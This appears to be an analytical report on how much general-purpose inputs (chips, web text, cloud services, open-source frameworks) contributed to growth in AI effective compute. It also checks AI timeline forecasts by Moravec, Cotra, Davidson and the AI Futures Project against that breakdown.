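*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) examines why companies give away machine learning frameworks. The research included interviews with 23 people, according to a summary by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. Large companies fund frameworks to recruit staff, to influence the tools that others use, and to make their own products more valuable. Google, for example, rents out computers to people who use TensorFlow. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, said Facebook supported it because the company's AI research group wanted to "solve AI". All these motives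 concern AI, so TensorFlow and PyTorch are AI-specific even though most users pay nothing.

No public rule seems to have addressed either framework's effect on AI when it came out. By contrast, France clearly aimed to promote AI when it decided to fund scikit-learn, a popular Python library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Osborne (2024), in *Public-private funding models in open source software development*, reports that the library's funding has included research grants, company sponsorship, small donations and a €32 million grant that France announced in its national AI strategy.

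Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also argue that the frameworks steered research, much as Hooker argues that chips did. PyTorch users can usually solve a problem with one web search. Fast Downward is the leading free tool for automated planning, an older branch of AI, and its users often have to ask on a special forum. Easier tools attract more researchers, who then improve the tools. The comparison is suggestive, but companies may have put engineers on PyTorch because deep learning was already working better. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that the two explanations are hard to separate.

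### Who controls the main projects

*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) distinguishes the right to use a technology from the right to control it. A company can let others use its technology while keeping control of it, as Google still does with TensorFlow and Meta did with PyTorch until 2022.

Outsiders did contribute. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) lists authors from Google, Nvidia, Twitter and two universities. But *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting trained models, and found that the host company's staff had made about 80% of the code changes that came from companies. Hugging Face, the company that hosts Transformers, also runs the main website for sharing such models. The host decides what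 goes into the next version and can change the licence. Users who object can "fork" the project by copying the last free version and developing it themselves.

In September 2022 Meta gave PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the PyTorch Foundation controls the project's website, code repository and social media accounts, while technical decisions remain with the project. Its first board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A foundation does not guarantee that power is shared. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research showing that IBM still dominated the Eclipse software projects long after setting up a foundation for them.

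PyTorch is the most important framework. In June 2022 it accounted for 62% of the public code accompanying AI papers, compared with 7% for TensorFlow, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. But on Nvidia's chips, it still relies on CUDA libraries that only Nvidia controls.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the site has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and not require Nvidia hardware.

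Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face's website, users and staff, and the influence that comes with them. It could already use the Transformers code for free, so the price is a poor measure of the code's value. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining its employees.

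Forking gives users some protection if Nvidia breaks its promise, and published code is also hard to restrict through export rules. But a fork would copy only the code, so a rival site would still have to store millions of models and persuade their makers to move. Subtler favouritism is also possible, because Huang's promise covers support for other chips but sets no standard for how quickly it must arrive or how well it must work. In 2022, four years before the deal, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell gave Hugging Face's choice of which chips to support first as an example of indirect control over AI.

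The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December 2026, the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027.

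## Adding up the contributions, period by period

The estimate starts with chips because they are the only outside input whose growth anyone has tracked year by year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, general chip progress supplied about 2% to 7% of the growth in effective compute after 2018. Better training text may have supplied up to another 30%. Nobody has measured how much cloud services and free software added. The log shares below are this report's calculations unless a source is named.

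### Training compute since 2018

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 in the largest models' training compute into three factors and fitted a yearly trend to each. It then refitted the trends to 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results depended on which models were in the data.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |
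| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |

The share for speed per chip is ln 1.41 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 / 1.294 = 27%. The three shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold a year, but Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth is 4.17-fold. They differ because Epoch AI does not know all three factors for every model. For the models where it does, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Using 4.17 as the total would lower the share of growth due to speed per chip only slightly, to 24%.

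The start date matters somewhat more. Measured from 2017, speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, probably because the V100, Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, came out that year. With the other two rates unchanged, speed per chip's share would be 33%.

Developers decided how many chips to use and how long to run them in order to train AI. About three-quarters of the growth in training compute therefore came from AI-specific spending and longer training runs. These figures don't capture outside help in increasing the number of chips, such as existing data centres, so any measured contribution from general technology would have to be in the remaining factor, speed per chip.

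### Adding algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 3.65 × 3 = 10.9-fold a year. Speed per chip then accounts for ln 1.41 / ln 10.9 = 14% of the growth, the number of chips for 22%, longer runs for 18% and efficiency for 46%.

Only part of the 14% came from general process technology. Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's chip gains attributes 13% to manufacturing, and 13% of 14% is about 2%. Measured by transistor density, manufacturing supplied 37% of the gain in training speed, which raises the result to 5%. All the chip progress that also helped users outside AI, measured by speed in 32-bit arithmetic, accounts for 49% of the gain, which raises the result to 7%. These shares cover 2012 to 2022. General progress mattered less after Nvidia added tensor cores, so 7% is probably too high for the years after 2018.

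A separate set of growth rates gives a similar share for hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, training compute about 4-fold and effective compute about 10-fold. On a log scale, hardware's share of the growth in effective compute is then ln 1.5 / ln 10 = 18%. Computing per dollar reflects falling prices as well as rising speed.

The 1.5-fold trend goes back six decades, long before anyone designed chips for neural networks, but it seems to have kept its pace in AI chips partly because Nvidia redesigned them for AI. Excluding the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, chip speed in Epoch AI's hardware database grew only about 20% a year, which gives a contribution of ln 1.2 / ln 10.9 = 8%. The whole 18% counts as general progress only if the trend would have continued at the same pace without AI.

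### How fast efficiency improves

The tripling is a convenient middle value, and published estimates lie well to either side of it. They also measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 tests into one capability number, *C*, and relates it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from more compute, and *b* rises as methods and data improve. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). With Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, that factor is about 6. The weakest part of this estimate is *k*, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with only four models each. Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The second family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the third gives 20.

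The same scale can also be used to split progress without calculating effective compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses it to find that better software added 0.30 capability points a year and more compute added 0.27. Compute therefore accounts for 47% of progress. Speed per chip accounts for 27% of compute's share, or 13% of all progress. This is reassuringly close to the earlier 14%, though both calculations use Epoch AI's data.

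In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied the cost of running models rather than training them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from competition reducing profit margins. To exclude this effect, they looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to the cost of computing because anyone can run them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left roughly 3-fold a year for algorithms. On a log scale, hardware accounted for 19% of the combined gain and algorithms for 81%.

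That 19% is not directly comparable with the 14% for training, because the training calculation also includes the number of chips and the length of runs. Without those two factors, speed per chip accounts for 24% and efficiency for 76%, which is fairly close to the split for prices. However, the price of reaching the highest scores on one science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, so the average depends on which scores are included. Running the best available model also became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, since newer models were larger or spent longer reasoning.

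Tadepalli's October 2026 review pools four estimates, with half the weight on the price study and a sixth on each of the others: the 2024 estimate for language models by Ho and colleagues, an estimate for image recognition, and the part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on the size of the run. The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), with a range from 1.5- to 7.5-fold. As the rate rises across that range, the share contributed by speed per chip falls from 20% to 10%.

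The pool is less suitable for dividing up past training progress than for studying AI speeding up its own development, where the cost of running models matters most. The last of its four rates, 9% a year, also covers only one component of efficiency growth. Without it, the pooled rate would be almost exactly 3-fold.

The agreement around 3-fold is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are for different quantities, which could have similar growth rates by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months. One covers pretraining over a decade, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is the price study.

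Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an estimate at the high end, 10-fold a year, but also a good reason to doubt it. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two networks have broadly similar designs. A simple comparison suggests a lower rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge.

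*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, but for matching a capability that another model already has. Developers can do that with little compute by training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model then looks very efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute used for the large one. The 60-fold rate is therefore a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

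The table applies each rate to growth since 2018. Its last three columns show the share of effective compute growth that came from general progress under the three definitions above.

| Efficiency gain a year | Speed per chip | Manufacturing, Dally's 13% | Manufacturing by density, 37% | All general chip progress, 49% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 17% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
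| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 16% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 3× | 14% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 11% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 60× (catching up) | 6% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

Raising the efficiency rate from 2.1-fold to 10-fold nearly halves the result, while changing the definition of general progress almost quadruples it. How much of Nvidia's chip gain counts as general therefore matters more here than efficiency, which is the subject of most of the public argument. The statistical noise in Epoch AI's chip trend hardly matters by comparison, since speed per chip stays between 13% and 16%.

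### Gains that depend on scale

All of these calculations treat efficiency as separate from compute, but some methods save a larger fraction of the compute in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory with only enough chips for the smaller run would gain little from this design unless it bought more.

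Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this effect was large. They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 2017 compute levels. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the same improvements gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

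Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the gain, on a log scale, to two scale-dependent changes. Moving all of that credit from algorithms to compute would go too far, because part of the benefit was available in small runs. Of the 3,360-fold gain, a factor of 20 required no growth in compute. The remaining factor of 168, or 63% on a log scale, required both the new methods and the larger runs. The Shapley method would split the credit for that part equally between algorithms and compute. The table applies these options to growth since 2018, with efficiency rising 2.1-fold a year.

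| Treatment of the efficiency gain | All training compute | Speed per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms get all of it | 64% | 17% |
| Compute gets half of the part that needed both | 75% | 20% |
| Compute gets all of the part that needed both | 87% | 23% |
| Compute gets the full 88% | 96% | 25% |

The equal split seems the most defensible, because researchers had to invent the transformer and someone had to pay for runs large enough to make it worthwhile. But this split probably moves slightly too much credit, because the largest runs of 2012 were already well above 10¹⁶ operations, with AlexNet using nearly 50 times that many.

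Even under the most extreme treatment, general chip progress accounts for only 12% of growth in effective compute, assuming it produced 49% of the chip gain. Most of the credit taken from algorithms goes to buying more chips and running them longer.

The size of the scale effect is uncertain, partly because the extrapolation is so long. Few researchers have also studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, and better settings could narrow its gap with the transformer. An earlier version of the same paper accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, about twice the current figure. The scale-independent part, a factor of 2.6, is the same in both versions.

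Other evidence suggests that the revised total is at least reasonable. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Its statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, but those with the largest training runs often had the best methods too. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a critique by Parker Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could cut the gain about tenfold. That would leave a gain of about 2,200-fold, or 2.0-fold a year.

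Ho doubts that scale explains everything, because capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a likelier cause. Davidson adds that the bias depends on how old the baseline is. Comparing a current model with a 2012 design counts the gains from a decade of growth in training runs as algorithmic progress. AI companies probably compare new methods with those from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so the distortion is small. The case for attributing more of the progress to compute is therefore stronger for the whole period since 2012 than for any single recent year.

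### From AlexNet to GPT-3

The contribution of the chips themselves can be checked over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2012 and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020. Training compute therefore grew about 660,000-fold in under eight years.

AlexNet ran on two GTX 580 gaming cards and GPT-3 on V100s. Nvidia's specifications put the GTX 580 at 1.58 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the V100 at up to 125 trillion in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, a 79-fold difference. The share due to faster chips is:

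ln 79 / ln 660,000 = 4.37 / 13.40 = 33%

More chips and longer runs supplied the remaining factor of about 8,300. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 performs 15.7 trillion operations a second, only 10 times as many as the GTX 580. On that measure, general progress that also benefited games and scientific programs accounts for 17% of the growth in training compute. The other 16 percentage points came from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

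Top speeds seem good enough here, though they can mislead. To train AlexNet in five and a half days, two cards would each have had to average about 0.5 trillion operations a second, or 31% of their top speed. If GPT-3's chips reached only 20% of theirs, the real gain per chip was 50-fold instead of 79-fold, and faster chips' share was 29%.

Including efficiency gains of 3-fold a year lowers faster chips' share of growth in effective compute to 20%, and the share from general chip progress to 11%. This step is less certain because AlexNet recognises images and GPT-3 writes text, so no single efficiency rate covers the progress from one to the other.

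General progress comes out higher here than in the years after 2018, partly because the window starts with a card that Nvidia had designed for games. The window also includes a period of unusually fast growth. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest models rose 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to mid-2020, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. This is possibly because early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it, while runs above roughly 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, part of the early growth used chips that other customers had made cheap and plentiful, but the log share counts it under the number of chips. Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and the date and size of the slowdown change when two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems are included.

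### Text, cloud services and software

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate out those gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, newer text made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data therefore accounted for 66% of the gain on a log scale.

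If that holds for larger runs, data accounts for 66% of the efficiency gains. Those gains make up 46% of growth in effective compute, so data's share of that growth is about 30%. Gundlach and colleagues used other studies to estimate that better data gave at most a 3-fold gain, which they left out of their total. Including a 3-fold gain would make data's share 12% of the efficiency gains and 5% of the growth in effective compute. The two results differ partly because they cover different years and use different tests, and it is unclear which is more accurate for the largest models.

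Outside text accounts for an unknown part of the 5% to 30%. The collections improved partly because developers copied more of the web, which other people had written, and partly because they got better at extracting and filtering it, which is AI-specific work. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year, outside inputs together could therefore account for anything from just over 2% to 37% of the growth, before counting cloud services and software. The range is wide mostly because the contribution of text is uncertain.

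Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens of training text, so we could also divide its growth between those two instead of between chips and time. From GPT-3 to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, training sets grew about 2.2-fold a year. With effective compute growing 10.9-fold a year, tokens would account for about 32% of that growth. Adding this share to the shares for chips would count the same growth twice.

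Log shares also don't measure what would have happened without the text. By the loss formula, training GPT-3 on a hundredth of the text would have raised its loss about as much as cutting its compute by a factor of 2,500.

Epoch AI's data contain only one weak sign of software's contribution. In the 22 models with suitable records, the fraction of the chips' top speed that training achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes 7% of the growth in training compute to this rise, with a range from 0% to 12%, but leaves it out of the main result because the sample is so small. Better software is one likely cause, but much of it would have been AI-specific, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, so the 7% does not measure the contribution of software built for other purposes. There is no comparable figure for cloud services. The number of chips includes rented ones, and nobody has recorded how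 many of those developers could have installed without the existing data centres.

### Estimates by period

No single measure works for all four periods. Log shares are unreliable before 2012 because they depend on which early model one starts from. Epoch AI's list includes a network from May 2010 that took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations and a language model from September 2010 that took 5.4 × 10¹⁶. AlexNet used 1,300 times as much compute as the network but only 9 times as much as the language model. If moving from a CPU to a GPU gave a 10-fold gain in speed, its log share would be 32% starting from the network and 106% starting from the language model. Losing gaming GPUs would have delayed progress by one to eight years, and this delay is a more informative measure for the period.

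For 2013 to 2017, the estimate compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012 with its P100 of 2016. Top speed rose 5.4-fold between the two chips, and 32-bit speed rose 2.7-fold. Training compute grew 6.9-fold a year. Most prominent networks then worked with images, so the estimate uses the efficiency rate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. On these figures, chips account for 15% of progress, or 9% if only the 32-bit gain counts. The halving time could be from 4 to 25 months, which widens the range to 6–19%.

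From 2024 to 2026, training compute grew about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For efficiency, Ho's rate of 10-fold a year is the natural choice because it includes post-training. Together these give 50-fold growth a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so hardware's share of the combined growth is ln 1.49 / ln 50 = 10%. By Dally's figures, process technology supplied about a fifth of the gain from the H100 to the B200, excluding the gain from shorter number formats. Its share of the combined growth is therefore about 2%, and AI customers now pay for much of that technology too.

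| Period | Chips as an outside input | Text, cloud services and software | Measure | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 2012 | Delay of 1 to 8 years without gaming GPUs | Not measurable | Counterfactual delay | Medium that GPUs mattered, low for the length |
| 2013 to 2017 | 6% to 19% | Not measurable | Log share of effective compute | Low |
| 2018 to 2023 | 1% to 12%, probably near 5% | Text: an unknown part of 5% to 30%. Cloud and software: not measurable | Log share of effective compute | Medium for chips, low for text |
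| 2024 to 2026 | Under 1% to 9% | Not measurable | Log share of effective compute | Low |

**To 2012**, the result depends most on who would have paid for a substitute, because larger budgets would have shortened the delay.

**From 2013 to 2017**, the result depends most on the efficiency rate, and almost as much on the choice between top speed and 32-bit speed. Nvidia's chips count as an outside input in this range because gamers still paid for most of their development.

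**From 2018 to 2023**, the chip estimate depends most on how general chip progress is defined. It reaches its upper limit of 12% only if the broadest definition is used and all the scale-dependent credit is moved to compute. The estimate for outside inputs as a whole depends more on how credit is divided between web text and filtering than on anything about chips.

**For 2024 to 2026**, varying the assumed efficiency rate from 2- to 50-fold a year changes the result by a factor of 2.4, and so does raising the assumed general share of chip progress from a fifth to a half.

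Effective compute is also a weaker measure of progress in the last period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning.

Yet pretraining has also sped up. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026. The published losses do not show how much of this came from larger runs, better methods or better data. If it came mainly from better methods, the share from general chip progress in 2026 is near the bottom of its range.

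## Checking a forecast for inputs it leaves out

General chip progress probably supplied around 5% of the growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2023, and outside text supplied an unknown amount more. Anyone who extends a past trend assumes that these contributions will continue, usually without mentioning them. A reader can check how much a forecast depends on that assumption in four steps.

1. List the inputs that the forecast tracks, such as spending, chip prices, researchers and algorithmic efficiency.
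2. Find the inputs that it folds into a time trend. "Performance doubles every seven months" names no inputs at all, so it assumes that whatever caused the doubling will keep growing at the same rate.
3. Ask who pays for each input and why. An outside input can speed up or stop for reasons unrelated to AI.
4. Rerun the forecast with the outside inputs growing more slowly, growing faster, and exhausted. If the result hardly changes, the forecaster can safely leave them out.

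### Giving AI spending too much credit

Suppose effective compute grows 11-fold a year, or 2.4 natural log units, and 0.35 of those units, a factor of 1.4, come from technology built for other purposes. AI companies' own spending and research then produce the other 2.05. A forecaster who ignores the outside contribution credits the companies with all 2.4 and overstates what they achieve by about 17% (2.4 / 2.05 = 1.17). These numbers are close to the ones for the years since 2018 if all improvement in speed per chip counts as outside, which is a generous estimate of the outside contribution.

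Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the outside share is *s*, the overstatement is *s* / (1 − *s*). With text included, the outside share ranges from just over 2% to 37%, so the overstatement ranges from 2% to 59% (own calculation).

The mistake doesn't affect the forecast as long as everything keeps growing at its old rate. The table shows the effect when growth rates change, assuming that the companies' contribution is proportional to the growth of their spending (own calculations).

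| What changes | Forecast, log units a year | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| AI spending grows half as fast | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Outside inputs stop improving | 2.4 | 2.05 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If AI spending slows, the forecast is too pessimistic, because chips would keep improving anyway. It is too optimistic if the outside inputs stall.

### Missing an input that has yet to arrive

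A forecaster can also leave out an outside input that does not matter yet. In 2005, someone predicting progress in neural networks from research budgets and CPU prices had little reason to think about gaming cards. A tenfold jump in computing per dollar is 2.3 log units. With fixed budgets, that equaled seven or eight years of ordinary hardware progress. At 2.4 log units a year, it would equal only about one year of progress.

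A forecast can allow for future windfalls even though nobody can list them. If the chance of a tenfold windfall were 10% a year (an invented figure), such windfalls would add an average of 0.23 natural log units a year, about a tenth of the current pace. One possible windfall is the video that carmakers record for their own purposes, though its value for training other AI systems is speculative.

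### Moravec's projection from computer power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based a forecast almost entirely on computer speed, an input from outside AI. He argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to its researchers.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates the brain's computing power from the retina's. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars.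 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

The forecast tracks speed and memory, treats both as time trends, and assumes that ordinary computer buyers will pay for them. Its date is therefore very sensitive to the doubling time. By Moravec's account, AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, so they needed another 17.6 doublings. These would take until 2024 at 18 months each, but until 2042 at 2.5 years each (own calculation).

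The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 gaming card released in 2025, does about 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations a second, although an operation is not quite the same as an instruction. But Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. The card could run a modest language model but would need about 2,100 years to train Apertus (own calculation).

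AI companies closed that gap by buying many chips, an input that Moravec's trend did not include. The economist Robin Hanson came close to identifying this omission in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether the pace of progress depended on the median researcher's computer or the fastest one available to any researcher. If it depended on the median, he pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up AI. The leading AI companies have since given supercomputers to a few researchers.

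Moravec also recognised that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and proposed building up that knowledge through several generations of robots. Apertus trained on roughly 60 terabytes of text (own calculation, assuming about four bytes per token). Moravec's estimate of the amount was about right, but most of the text came from people writing for one another on the web.

Many AI researchers thought that hardware was not the obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec has turned out to be much closer to the truth about hardware. But a forecast based on hardware alone would have missed most of the growth in effective compute since 2018.

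### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) added spending and algorithms. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first estimated how much training compute would produce "transformative" AI, which changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates came from six comparisons with biology. The lowest, based on the brain's activity over a childhood, was about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest, based on all of evolution, was about 10⁴¹.

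Cotra then projected when a developer could afford such a run. The projection assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of US national output. Cotra also assumed that developers would find enough training data.

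After 2025 these rates add up to about 0.90 log units a year, and hardware supplies 0.28 of that, or 31%. Without hardware progress, any given increase would take 44% longer (own calculations). General chip progress matters much more in Cotra's forecast than it did in the growth since 2018, because Cotra expected everything else to grow slowly.

The forecast did well on training compute. Cotra started from about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020, so $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 (own calculation). The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by then. The forecast went wrong on algorithmic efficiency, which would have improved 3- to 6-fold in five years at Cotra's rates. Tripling every year gives a 243-fold improvement over the same period.

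Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. Both dates now look late, mainly because methods and data improved faster than expected. Some of the better data was text that other people had written.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, built on Cotra's work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and research, including the design of chips and software. Its success attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and research.

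Davidson thus treated better hardware as a result of research effort instead of a trend over time, which is an improvement under the second step of the check. But the model does not identify which customers paid for past chip research, and it has no separate input for training data.

Davidson's central estimate was that training AI to do all cognitive work would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods. Training AI to do 20% of it would take a ten-thousandth as many, or 10³². In the model, AI reached these two levels about three years apart.

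Suppose the largest training run of 2026 used about 10²⁷ operations. Matching it with 2020 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations if efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, or 10³³ if it has grown tenfold a year (own calculation). The 20% threshold lies inside this range, so the model's timeline could be right or much too slow. No measurement of the share of cognitive work AI can do is precise enough to show which.

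The model includes AI speeding up AI research, and this has clearly begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra research labour from AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing for experiments. This rules out the strongest claims some economists had made about such shortages. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow research later, and always considered this the most plausible version of the claim.

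### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model in which researchers, computing and AI assistance together raise effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set the level of effective compute at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers. One extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, one uses AI companies' revenue, and the one they prefer uses how much AI speeds up programmers.

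A simplified version of that preferred method shows how a time trend leaves out inputs. Let *u* be the speed-up, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 at the threshold. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the threshold in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027, and 7.5 months gives April 2029 (own calculations). The calculation has no terms for chips, text or electricity. If a shortage of any of these slowed AI down, the forecast would reflect it only afterwards, through a longer doubling time.

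In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

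The update's unanimous forecast is now that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Separate calculations in the update give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from keeping only the runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That is a sensible way to use new evidence, but those runs come from a model that had just failed badly.

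Hardware enters the full model through the compute used for training and experiments, while better data counts as software progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) allow for limits on growth in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where they expect training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, before accounting for any help from AI. The simple extrapolations in the November update mostly leave out such limits.

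It is too early to grade the November forecast, but the group's earlier work can be checked. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. The 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, so AI's contribution to research has moved faster, relative to the scenario, than most of what it predicted.

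The group has revised its dates mainly because of evidence about AI itself. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028: a new version of METR's task measurements, results from newer models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and a lower threshold, which Kokotajlo adopted after seeing how good one new model was. The list does not include changes in the supply of chips, power or text.

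### The case for leaving outside inputs out

That omission may now be reasonable, because AI companies are Nvidia's main customers, they pay for much of the work on training data, and their models do part of the research. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that it could in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and the simulations leave out limits on the compute for training and experiments.

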